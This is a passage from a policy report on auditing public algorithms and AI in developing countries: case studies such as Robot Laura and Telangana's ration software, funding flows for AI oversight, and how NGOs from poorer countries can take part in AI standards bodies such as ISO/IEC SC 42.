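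Nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it fixed any of this. Chile's rules for its child-protection data, Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026), still include a "targeting instrument" for spotting risks to children, but do not specify whether it is the model Eticas examined.

### Hospital alarms, cameras and ration cards

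The IDB did publish a different Eticas audit, of the Brazilian system Robot Laura. Laura warns hospital staff when a patient seems likely to deteriorate, based on the last five sets of vital signs. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Its developer volunteered for the audit, according to the IDB's blog. The bank was not neutral, since it had approved a $160,000 project with Laura the year before (IDB, *Laura Digital Emergency Department*).

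The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff and analysed 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital. Laura predicted that 31.2% of the men and 26.2% of the women would die, but only 17.4% of the men and 12.3% of the women did. The over-prediction was deliberate, because extra alarms are acceptable on a ward if fewer dying patients are missed. But the alarms were much less reliable for young women than for young men. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alarms for men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those for women. Laura also missed a disproportionate share of the young women who did deteriorate.

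Few people that young die in hospital, so these percentages are probably based on a small number of patients. Eticas advised the developer to warn hospitals about younger women, recalibrate the system and publish its error rates by group. Eticas Research and Consulting's *Robô Laura*, which is in Portuguese, explains the reasoning and also covers data protection and whether such a system is desirable.

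Auditors in Buenos Aires gained access to the city's face recognition system through a court. Two Argentine groups, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge against the system, which could legally search only for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022 the court ordered technical examinations. They showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and a judge declared the system unconstitutional. Testing how accurately the cameras recognised faces would not have revealed these searches.

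A University of Buenos Aires laboratory audited software without having access to it. The Argentine province of Salta had used the software to predict which girls would become pregnant, and the laboratory reconstructed the method from what the software's makers had published. It found bias in the database and contamination in the training data. Contamination usually means that the same or nearly the same cases appear in both the training and test data, which makes a model seem to perform better than it does.

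Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika, record-matching software that had caused families in the Indian state of Telangana to lose their food rations, but could not complete the audit. The state withheld the source code on the grounds that a private company, Posidex, owns the technology. Indian law lets officials withhold trade secrets unless the public interest in disclosure is greater. Amnesty objects that the officials never considered the public interest.

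The researchers planned instead to test EntityMatch, a general product that Posidex sells and the basis of the state's system. They would send records of invented people through its API and see which ones it treated as the same person. For example, they might have entered a rickshaw puller and a car owner with similar names. Journalists had obtained documents showing how the state laid out its records, which would have helped make the test records realistic. But the software cost too much, and Amnesty warns that a buyer may also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Posidex had not answered Amnesty's letter by the time the study came out.

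Even a completed audit would have left out the state's own settings. The most important is the threshold, which sets how similar two records must be before the software joins them. If it is too low, the software may record a stranger's car as a widow's, and she stops receiving rice. Some people collect benefits twice if it is too high. Amnesty argues that a government anxious to save money will tolerate wrongly denying benefits more readily than paying them twice. The state government says, in a defence reproduced by the Pulitzer Center, that the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That may be true, but it does not show how many people the software wrongly excludes.

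Eticas had the easiest access in its thirteen assessments with GIZ, between 2022 and 2026. GIZ supported the projects, and their teams shared documents, code, data and models. Eticas found something to fix in every system. It advised the makers of a Ugandan coffee-yield tool to include more women in the training data and to anonymise farmers' records before releasing them. It recommended that a Rwandan landslide warning system add data on population and construction, so that its risk maps would stay current as people moved and built. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when such changes are easier to make. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't count these light checks as audits. They also found that teams gained no certificate, contract or easier funding by following all the advice.

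### From risk scores to chatbots

Most of these systems are unrelated to frontier models. But five of the thirteen GIZ assessments covered services that answer questions in words, including the farm-advice platform for Kenya and Bihar. The assessment of that platform shows how much of the experience with older systems applies to frontier models.

The platform's prepared questions and its measures of how well the software retrieves documents are sensible stand-ins, but they don't show whether the advice helps a farmer's harvest. An answer can match its source perfectly and still recommend a pesticide that no shop in the district sells.

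Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 answers contain a dangerous dose, and the team adds a filter that holds back 5% of answers for a person to read. A filter truthfully advertised with a score of 0.94 might catch 73% of the dangerous answers. Out of 100,000 answers, staff would then have to read 5,000 to find 219 dangerous ones, and another 81 would still reach farmers.

A farmer who writes in Maithili, one of Bihar's languages, may be in much the same position as the 17-year-olds if the model was trained on little Maithili but still answers confidently. Not asking for a farmer's sex does not make a platform's advice neutral, because the model may infer the farmer's sex from a name or a turn of phrase.

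Auditing a farm-advice platform built on a language model is harder in other ways. The Chilean model was a regression, a formula whose weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it, whereas the company behind a language model can replace it at any time and leave an audit out of date. Even with the platform team's full cooperation, an auditor has no more access to the model's training data than any other outsider, because the team can share only what it has. In the terms used earlier, the audit is second-party for the platform and third-party for the model. Outcomes are also harder to check, because nobody routinely records what farmers did with the advice, whereas the Chilean state knew which children it had separated.

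Amnesty's failed plan would be easier to carry out here. An auditor could afford API access to the frontier model the platform uses and send it questions from invented farmers. The test would have the same limitation as a test of EntityMatch, because the auditor would not have the platform's instructions or document collection.

### Why nobody audits most systems

No law required any of Eticas's audits or assessments. A development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for each one. Since 2022, Chile's standard contract for public AI projects has let agencies ask for an independent audit without requiring one, according to Consejo para la Transparencia's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). A legal duty may also achieve little by itself. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers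 covered published one.

Access to documents is a problem even where citizens have a right to information. In September 2025 the Consejo para la Transparencia, Chile's transparency council, posed as an ordinary member of the public and asked 18 public bodies for documents about their automated decision systems, including any audit reports. Six broke the access rules, mostly by leaving parts of the request unanswered. The science ministry had no documents to send because none remained after the minister's office that developed its system left in March 2022. Ten bodies had set up a web page for information about their algorithms, but only three had published any there.

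GobLab's director similarly found that 80% of the systems the laboratory detected have no information on the institution's website and that 78% use personal data (Hermosilla, 2026). In India, a journalist on the welfare investigation wrote for the Pulitzer Center that he never received the files he had requested, even after an appeal authority told officials to hand them over.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think others exaggerate this obstacle, because outsiders can study what happens to the people a system scores. The Salta audit and the Facebook advertisements support this view, but the Telangana case supports it only in part. Reporters there could show that families had wrongly lost their rations, but without access to the software nobody could establish how often the cause was the matching rather than bad records or a careless clerk.

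Trained auditors are also scarce. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) lists capacity gaps among the main challenges for developing economies, along with legal and political hurdles. Britain had 524 firms selling some form of AI assurance in 2024, though only 84 specialised in it. In a 2022 survey, only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit.

Where experts are few, it is also hard to keep the people who build systems separate from those who examine them. GobLab, which assesses Chilean government models, belongs to the university that helped build the Child Alert System. It could hardly be that system's independent auditor, though this doesn't make its assessments wrong. To increase the number of investigators, Amnesty International shares its methods in the *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) with anyone who wants to investigate a public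 algorithm.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that skills follow paid work, so the real shortage is of funding. They say their own engagements were small and inexpensive because several hundred earlier audits and assessments had taught them where to look. A group in Kampala starting its first audit would not have that experience.

Some audits have not been published. Eticas counts three full audits of its own but could publish only one. One of the unpublished audits examined a national system that matched job seekers to vacancies and held records on more than 25,000 people. Other consultants presumably have unpublished audits too, so the number of published audits understates the total by an unknown amount.

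This may also make the published record too favourable if the bodies that commission audits release the reassuring ones. Medicine had a similar problem. Among large publicly funded heart trials in the United States, 57% reported a benefit before researchers had to register trials in advance, and 8% afterwards. Two suppressed audits are far too few to prove the same pattern among audits, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the unpublished child-welfare report more alarming than the one on Laura.

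The obstacles differed from case to case. The child-welfare audit had money, skilled people and the data, but it had no effect because nobody outside could read it. Amnesty had skilled people and a plan but no affordable access. For most of the 234 Latin American algorithms, apparently nobody even asked for an audit. A law could address all three problems by requiring agencies to commission audits, open their systems to the auditors and publish the results, but New York's experience shows that somebody would have to enforce it.

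Publishing an audit seems to be the minimum. Without publication, caseworkers do not learn what the model misses, courts have nothing to cite, and nobody can check later whether the ministry kept its promises. Publication still guarantees very little. After the Telangana stories appeared, representatives of excluded families planned to use them in court, and the central government's think tank took note internally, according to the Pulitzer Center. But within days, The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was still using the same software to issue new cards.

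Compulsory publication could deter volunteers like Laura's developer. A full report might also expose personal data, or show an attacker how to plant instructions in a farm-advice service. These risks are reasons to agree before the audit starts on what to withhold and for how long, but they don't justify letting the audited body decide once it has seen the results. Amnesty wants governments and companies to register their audits publicly in advance. Parents in 2020 could at least have learned from such a register that somebody had examined the model ranking their children, and that the report was missing.

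## Who pays for this work, and on what terms?

Most of the large sums that funders announce for AI in poorer countries are for using it, and money for checking it is much scarcer. The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on expanding access to AI, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). In Cape Town, a fellowship for AI safety researchers had money for six people and room for nine more when it appealed for donors on Manifund, a fundraising website. The nine extra places would have cost $184,500, or about $20,500 each.

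### Pledges and payments

In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimated that dedicated funding for AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. That estimate is probably already too low, because the Gates Foundation's plan alone, announced in September, averages $500 million a year.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also list three large initiatives for AI in the public interest. Current AI started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has committed money to 144 organisations. The grants paid so far have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, public education and community work. As far as they know, none of the three requires an independent evaluation of the AI systems it helps fund.

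Among aid agencies, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) jointly run a programme called AI4D. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, the programme supports university laboratories, local datasets, policy research and AI products for health, farming and other fields. The two agencies also back the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which will run experiments to find out which AI tools help people. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* puts Britain's contribution to the alliance at £1 million. Germany's GIZ paid for Eticas's thirteen assessments.

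| Funder | Amount | Stage | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates Foundation | At least $1 billion over two years | Plan, September 2026 | Wider access to AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Pledge, 2025 | AI that serves people |
| Current AI | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | Pledge, 2025 | AI in the public interest |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million over four years | Commitment, May 2026 | Programmes that use Claude, plus datasets and benchmarks |
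| McGovern Foundation | $73.5 million | Commitment to 144 organisations | "AI for humanity" |
| AI4D | More than CAD 100 million, about US$72 million | Under way, 2025 to 2029 | Laboratories, policy research, AI products |
| AI Evidence Alliance | £2.75 million, about US$3.7 million | Launched October 2025 | Experiments on AI tools |

Only the alliance exists solely to find out whether AI works, and its budget is less than half of 1% of what the Gates Foundation plans to spend. Brazil's government has divided its money similarly. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that less than half of 1% of this is for oversight, which would be under $21 million.

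The other programmes do pay for some checking. AI4D funds the Global Index on Responsible AI and the African safety hub in Cape Town. But it also put CAD 8.4 million into giving African researchers access to computing power, according to IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*, compared with CAD 3 million for a network that studies responsible AI policy in Asia, according to IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory*. The computing money could support checking as well as using AI, because a group could run evaluations of open-weight models on the same computers.

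Labels can also mislead. The McGovern Foundation supports ICAAD, an NGO that campaigns against discrimination, in using AI to automate part of its analysis of how judges treat domestic and sexual violence. This work may well be valuable, but it doesn't monitor AI.

Some pledges may never be paid. In September 2024 the US State Department promised $10 million to widen access to AI and another $23 million for its responsible use and governance, according to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*. Four months later a new administration froze nearly all foreign aid, so the $33 million is poor evidence of what any NGO received.

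### How much reaches local groups

Funders vary too much to be summarised by a single percentage. Some grants are open only to local organisations. For a 2025 call on AI's social and economic effects in Africa, IDRC required applicants to be legally registered in a low- or middle-income African country, according to the University of Cape Town (2025). AI4D lists an earlier grant of about CAD 1.2 million to Research ICT Africa for a centre on AI and justice.

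At the other end, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) reported that only about a tenth of its eligible funding went directly to local organisations in 2022 and 2023. If AI funders gave local groups the same share, those groups would receive $35 million to $60 million of the $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly for building and using AI. The Evidence Alliance is somewhere in between. It aims to strengthen local research leadership, but two international research organisations lead it: J-PAL, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and IDinsight.

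Even money reserved for local groups can be hard for the smallest ones to get. IDRC's 2025 call offered CAD 1 million over three years, or about US$240,000 a year. Freelance reporters could not apply. The grant could be several times the whole budget of the four-person health group in Bahir Dar, and IDRC wanted applicants to show institutional capacity, so the group would probably have to join a university's application and accept whatever share it was offered.

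### After the aid cuts

The United States closed USAID in July 2025. By the agency's count, it supported more than 700 independent news outlets in 2023. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, which works with newsrooms in many poorer countries, laid off about a fifth of its staff after the US aid freeze. CubaNet, which covers Cuba from Florida, asked its readers for donations. Neither specialises in AI, but both do the same kind of slow work with documents and sources that uncovered the contracts behind ChatGPT's filter and Telangana's welfare software.

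The effect on groups that monitor AI is harder to see. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) lists USAID among the funders of the index's first edition. The Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the index, did not list USAID among its funders for 2025/26, but the grant may simply have ended. The second edition went ahead with Canadian and British money.

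That leaves the index dependent on fewer governments, and Britain is also cutting aid, from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. When AI4D expanded into Asia and the Pacific, Britain contributed CAD 34.7 million, five-sixths of the new money, and IDRC contributed CAD 6.9 million. IDRC could hardly replace Britain's share.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to build lasting records of what AI does to people, modeled on the Demographic and Health Surveys. USAID had funded these surveys since 1984, and they made public health data comparable across about 90 countries. The United States ended its funding in early 2025 after a change of government, despite forty years of useful results. A new register of AI incidents would be even more vulnerable to such a change.

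### Google, Meta and the Global Center on AI Governance

The Global Center's latest annual report lists seven funders: IDRC, the Canadian government, FCDO, GIZ, South Africa's science ministry, the Gates Foundation and Luminate, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up. The report's contents page lists no financial statements, so outsiders have to look to the funders for amounts. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists funding of CAD 2,998,974 over 27 months for the first edition of the index. Even if all of it had gone into gathering data on the 138 countries covered, that would have been less than CAD 22,000 per country, and part of it was for a programme of small grants.

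The annual report lists Google and Meta as partners rather than funders, although both commissioned work from the centre in 2025. Google's commission included training materials for Africa's data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law against companies such as Google. Meta's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey commissioned a report on how governments there could align their AI rules, including "practical pathways for balancing innovation with safety".

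The funding can matter even if neither company changed a word of the training manual. Writers who hope for another contract might, perhaps without noticing, slightly soften a chapter on, for example, what a regulator should do when a company refuses to hand over its records. A regulator in Accra who reads the manual can't tell whether that happened. The centre may equally have written what it would have written for anyone, but it has no easy way to prove that.

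Rachel Adams, the centre's chief executive, calls it "rigorous, independent, globally connected". In her annual report message, she names Google and Meta among its partners but does not explain what rules apply to work they commission. The centre's online magazine has a stated principle of putting intellectual independence before promotional or paid content.

Having many funders gives the centre some protection. The centre used Luminate's money to publish a report on technology and justice in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that places current technology in a long history of extraction. An organisation that depended on one company's commissions would find such a report harder to publish.

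Other organisations have stricter rules. GovAI, a research institute in Britain, does not accept donations from for-profit organisations. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the Partnership on AI takes money from technology companies but treats its main corporate funding as general support, so no company buys a particular report. By that standard, the commissions from Google and Meta are riskier than general support because the company chooses the subject.

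A ban on corporate money does not remove every conflict of interest either. Most of GovAI's funding has come from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A 13-person centre in South Africa may also have fewer alternatives to corporate money than an institute in Britain. It could more easily disclose the amount of each commission, who chose the subject, and whether the client could edit the text or stop its publication than refuse the money.

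### What stops other NGOs

Most NGOs do no AI work that a company might want to pay for. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, received 293 responses to a survey of its members, interviewed seven experts and held one discussion with eight NGO representatives (*Introduction and Methodology*). Its *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* reports that 17% of respondents try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, about a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

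That is about 50 organisations already active and perhaps 100 that want to be. But these members chose to answer questions about AI, and not all of them are in poorer countries, so the share among NGOs there could be lower. CIVICUS also asked about advocacy, which can consist of one letter to a ministry, so probably far fewer than 50 have tested a model.

Respondents gave several reasons for not taking part in AI oversight. A Ugandan organisation lacked expertise and could not afford to attend meetings where it might have gained it. A respondent in Nigeria wrote of "severe talent scarcity" and said there were no local experts to audit companies' systems. Asked what prevented oversight, 45% of respondents cited organisations that do not disclose when and how they use AI, and 38% cited developers that do not explain how their systems work.

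Some groups were afraid to speak out about AI. One respondent wrote that NGOs may face retaliation or lose their registration if they criticise a government's AI. An organisation in Afghanistan said it did no direct advocacy on AI because of security concerns and official restrictions.

Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, told CIVICUS that whether money is short depends on the question being asked. She said there was plenty for groups in India that want to work with AI companies, set up a safety institute or help the government write rules, but that "people cut you out" if you ask whether the police or the welfare office should use AI at all. This is one person's account, and she works in the field that she says is short of money. But it fits the pattern of the large pledges, since a funder that has promised to bring AI to millions of people has little reason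 to pay somebody to argue against it.

### Is money the real shortage?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the lack of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They cite American securities law, which created the modern financial audit industry in the 1930s, as evidence that people develop the skills once there is paid work. Eticas has a commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

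Many people want to do this work. When the Global Center advertised for experts to gather data for the second edition of its index, more than 1,000 people applied, and it ended up with a network of about 150. It planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people but had to admit over 1,000. However, someone who can score a country's AI policy cannot necessarily examine a hospital's software, and people with technical skills have better-paid options.

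Training also takes years. If every funder demanded audits in January, most of the contracts would go to those who can already do them, mainly firms in rich countries and Eticas itself. Local groups could learn as subcontractors, but the best of them would soon receive offers from abroad. In 2025 and 2026, the Global Center's chief executive and its executive director both took up posts at universities in richer countries, though the annual report still lists them in their old roles. Such posts bring contacts and prestige, but they also take up time that a team of 13 can hardly spare.

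Legal restrictions are the clearest case where more money wouldn't solve the problem, because they can keep the money out. Until 2019, Ethiopian law barred groups working on human rights from getting more than 10% of their income from abroad, so the Bahir Dar group might have had to turn down most of a grant. Since 2020, India has banned NGOs from passing foreign donations on to other organisations, so a research centre in Delhi can't share a large foreign grant with small groups in Bihar. El Salvador introduced a 30% tax on foreign funding for many NGOs in 2025. A funder can increase its grant to cover the tax, but more money can't restore an NGO's registration once it has been cancelled.

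So the claim holds best where a funder pays for the AI system itself and can refuse to pay unless the developer lets an auditor in. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make five demands of such funders:

1. require independent evaluation as a condition of funding, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people, and include its cost in the project's budget
2. evaluate what happens to people, with communities and local experts involved
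3. add AI risks to the checks that funders already make on applicants and projects
4. secure publication by contract before anyone knows the findings
5. pay for open tools and data that do not depend on one company

They also want funders to build the necessary skills in the countries where the systems run. They know of no major funder that meets even the first demand. The World Bank's rules on the social and environmental effects of its projects do not mention AI.

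The first demand would not cost much. If funders set aside 2% of the $350 million to $600 million a year, the resulting $7 million to $12 million would pay for 140 to 240 evaluations annually, at an assumed $50,000 each. Fewer than 20 were published in the past decade. The fourth demand costs almost nothing and would have prevented the suppression of the Latin American child-welfare audit.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard praise the Equator Principles, under which banks require borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. Those rules helped to create a profession of consultants who do the assessments. But the borrower usually chooses and pays the consultant, who then has a reason not to find anything that would stop the project. AI funders could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the evaluator themselves.

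All five demands depend on a funder with some control over the system. They would cover a clinic chatbot in Malawi that a foundation pays for, but not a woman in Blantyre who asks ChatGPT directly or a state government that buys welfare software with its own tax revenue. Groups that monitor those uses need grants that are not tied to any one project, and their funders will have no contract they can use to get access to the company or ministry.

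### Claude and the benchmarks for it

The $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation would be a good place to try the five demands. It is four times the size of OpenAI's deal with the foundation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million*. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the foundation provides grants, expertise and programme design, while Anthropic contributes Claude credits and its technical staff's time. Some of the work is in the United States, so not all of the money is for poorer countries.

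Anthropic's credits are worth less to a local group than their stated value because the group can't use them to pay people such as midwives. In the Amharic test about pregnancy, credits would have covered only about 8% of the cost. They also cost Anthropic less than their list price, and they encourage ministries and charities to build services on Claude that those organizations will have to pay for later.

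The partners will also create benchmarks for health care, education and farming. Anthropic says the farming benchmarks will measure how its own models perform, and that it will release the benchmarks as public goods. It promised the first public tools for education by the end of 2026.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Few others are paying for such benchmarks, and a developer that measures its model's mistakes can correct them before a farmer sees them. Once the questions are public, outsiders can examine them and use them to test rival models. The foundation also has decades of experience in health and farming, which Anthropic lacks.

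A company that helps decide what counts as a good score for its own product may end up with a misleading score even if it doesn't cheat. If a maternal health benchmark had 500 questions in English and 20 in Chichewa, a model that answered every English question correctly but only 5 of the Chichewa ones would score 97%. A health minister in Lilongwe who saw that figure would not know that the model fails three-quarters of the time in the language most of her patients speak. Anthropic's staff might choose such a mix simply because English questions are easier to find.

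The Gates Foundation could prevent much of this because it supplies the grant money. It could pay an independent group to write part of each benchmark, keep some questions secret, and publish separate scores for each language and each company's model. Anthropic could also help pay. In September 2026 it said that it and Accenture expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation of frontier models (*Partnerships*). $1 million of that would cover the nine extra places in Cape Town five times over.

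A second opportunity is the language coalition that the foundation launched the same month, with Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation among its 60 members. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the members agree on the need to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". The foundation knows the risk, because its annual report warned about the Malawian phrase for waters breaking. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that a secretariat will track each member's promises, but that the members were still working out how to govern the coalition. They could still have somebody who does not sell a model write and guard the test questions.

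## Who has a seat in standards bodies and government testing networks?

Developers may ignore an excellent foundation-funded benchmark in Chichewa, but they would find a technical standard harder to ignore. A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or describes agreed methods, and it is usually voluntary until a law, tender or certificate refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a company following the official European standards meets the parts of the law those standards cover. If a standard accepted tests in English alone, a company could test only in English, and few officials would know enough to ask for more.

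Countries also use international standards that they had little part in writing. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The Uganda National Bureau of Standards' *Work Plan for the Development of Uganda Standards* for the first half of 2026 includes an international framework, published in 2022, for describing machine-learning systems. Ugandans who wanted different wording would have needed to request it before publication.

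### How a text becomes a standard

The main international committee for AI standards, SC 42, belongs jointly to two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The American standards institute runs the committee's secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, will chair it until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

SC 42's members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. Participating members vote on the committee's decisions, while observing members can read and comment on drafts. A standard usually goes through five steps:

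1. A member proposes a project. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must each name an expert to work on it.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The committee circulates the draft, and national bodies send comments on particular lines.
4. A revised draft goes to a wider ballot. It needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2025).
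5. National bodies confirm the final text by the same margin, and ISO and the IEC publish it.

A few words can matter most at the third step. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If a draft says that evaluators "should" collect test phrases from speakers of every language in which a system is offered, the Nairobi firm behind the clinic chatbot could skip this and still comply. If it said "shall", the firm would have to ask Swahili speakers, and a midwife might well have mentioned the bottle.

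An NGO has to make its case early, because ISO/IEC rules forbid formal discussion of a draft in meetings while members are voting on it. Votes may not decide much by then. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) covers 34 resolutions and treats each as unanimous unless it notes a disagreement.

The process is also slow. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that SC 42 set up an advisory group on AI management systems in October 2019 and approved a project plan a year later. The resulting standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. A standard that named particular test questions would be out of date before anyone could use it, so it makes more sense for NGOs to argue about methods.

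### Which countries vote?

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). ISO counted 31 and 16 in December 2020. In the plan, "developing" countries make up more than 33% of members, or at least 25 of the 75. The plan does not define "developing" or show how many of these countries vote and how many only observe.

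The table gives a rough idea of who votes. It sorts the 41 participating members on an earlier list by World Bank income group as of mid-2025. The committee has grown since that list was made, so the current numbers will differ somewhat.

| Income group | Voting members | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 3 | DR Congo, Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | 4 | Egypt, India, Philippines, Zimbabwe |
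| Upper-middle | 6 | Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Turkey |
| High | 28 | Among them the United States, Japan, Germany and Singapore |

Poorer countries held 13 of the 41 votes, or 12 without China, which is more than one might expect given the complaints about exclusion. If all of today's 49 participating members voted on a draft standard and nobody else did, 13 votes against would stop it. But China, Rwanda and Ecuador have no particular reason to vote together, and an NGO usually wants a better standard rather than none.

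The convenors, who run the working groups, come from a narrower set of countries. Of the 13 that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed in November 2024, one was from China, one was from South Africa, and the rest were from high-income countries. The South African, Avashlin Moodley, helps lead the group on software that processes human language. This is probably the most useful group for people concerned with how software handles Swahili idioms, because its projects include a standard for evaluating such software.

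Kenya also has a senior post on a related ISO committee. *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO Assembly in Kigali* (Kipkemoi, 2025) names Caroline Outa as chair of the committee on conformity assessment, which sets general rules for checking whether products and organisations meet standards. That committee has a joint group with SC 42 on certifying AI systems.

National delegations differ a great deal in their backing. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin among the participants in the American committee. These companies can pay people to read drafts full time, and the drafts will affect their products.

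### Ways in for an NGO

An NGO normally takes part in international standards work through its national standards body, which gathers local companies, universities and officials to agree on the country's comments and votes. The NGO can also ask that body to nominate someone from the NGO's staff as an expert in a working group. A health NGO in Nairobi would start with the Kenya Bureau of Standards.

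The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* includes two people from Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit that builds AI tools for health and farming. Both had said they would contribute to ISO/IEC 42005, the standard on assessing how an AI system affects people, which is close to what Orembo and Eticas want somebody to measure. The remark "No further response" appears beside each name, and one of the two had left Wadhwani AI. The list gives no reason for their silence, but a small organisation can easily lose its only specialist to another job.

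Large international groups can become liaison organisations, which may comment on drafts and send experts but cannot vote. ISO lists 26 that work with the whole committee, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI. Three more, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, work with particular groups within it. All 29 are headquartered in Europe or North America. ISO expects a liaison organisation to have members worldwide or across a broad region, so the four-person group in Bahir Dar could not become one. It might be able to submit a comment through Consumers International, which has member groups in many poorer countries.

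Taking part in standards work costs much more than any fee. The ISO/IEC directives count travel and experts' time as part of the total cost of making a standard. The table shows the estimated amount an NGO in Nairobi would spend on one standard over three years, assuming two week-long meetings a year, $2,500 per trip and $150 per day of a specialist's time.

| Expense | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
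| Travel | 6 trips | $15,000 |
| Time in meetings | 30 days | $4,500 |
| Reading, online calls and writing comments | 75 days | $11,250 |
| Total | | $30,750 |

Any fees charged by a national standards body would be extra. For the same money, the group in Bahir Dar could pay midwives to grade its Amharic test 38 times. Unlike the test, the three years of meetings might produce nothing, because the working group can reject every comment.

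Joining online would save the $15,000 for travel, and about half of the roughly 250 people at SC 42's main meetings already join this way. In Digital Watch's *Internet standards and human rights* (2023), Colin Perkins, an academic who works on internet standards, recommends remote participation for people without funding but concedes that it may be less effective than being there. People at the meetings often settle wording over coffee. A week of video meetings held during European afternoons is also harder for someone in Manila than for someone in Nairobi.

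There seems to be no documented case of an NGO from a poorer country changing the text of an AI standard. It may have happened without a public record, since SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login and standards do not credit individual comments. The closest public example is Gautam Banerjee, an Indian expert whom SC 42 reappointed in 2020 as editor of a standard on big data analytics. Editors have real influence over wording, but the record lists him under India, not an NGO.

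NGOs that do take part have to learn an unfamiliar vocabulary. In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, the Global Network Initiative complains that standards often cover only a few human rights, or replace them with words such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust". At that summit in December 2025, the main international standards bodies promised human-centred and inclusive AI standards, but the promise does not pay for the time NGOs spend taking part.

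SC 42's new projects include work on reporting AI incidents, where local evidence could be decisive. A Kenyan expert who brought the clinic case to the working group could ask for incident reports to include a field for the language of the conversation. This would be a small, easy change that other countries have little reason to oppose.

### Brussels, the ITU and the IEEE

SC 42 is one of several bodies that write AI standards. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes a shared database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. A small NGO has to choose which bodies to join, and the easiest to join are not the ones with the most legal force.

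| Body | Who decides | How an NGO from a poorer country can take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SC 42 | National standards bodies | Through its national body or an international liaison organisation |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU's AI Act | National standards bodies from 34 European countries | Mostly through a European partner |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Mainly governments | In a government delegation, as a paying member, or in temporary groups open to everyone |
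| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individual experts, or companies in some groups | By joining a working group directly |

The European committee matters most for companies that want to sell in the EU, including a Kenyan firm that screens job applicants for a German employer. A few poorer European countries, such as North Macedonia, have a vote in it, but Kenya doesn't. European civil society also takes part, with some EU funding for groups that represent consumers and workers. But Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group in Brussels, found in early 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies.

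ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and the European committee work together, and a text can pass from one to the other. For instance, SC 42 planned a joint ballot with the European committee on rules for AI in safety equipment. An NGO in Nairobi that improves an SC 42 draft may therefore also change a European standard, without a seat in Brussels.

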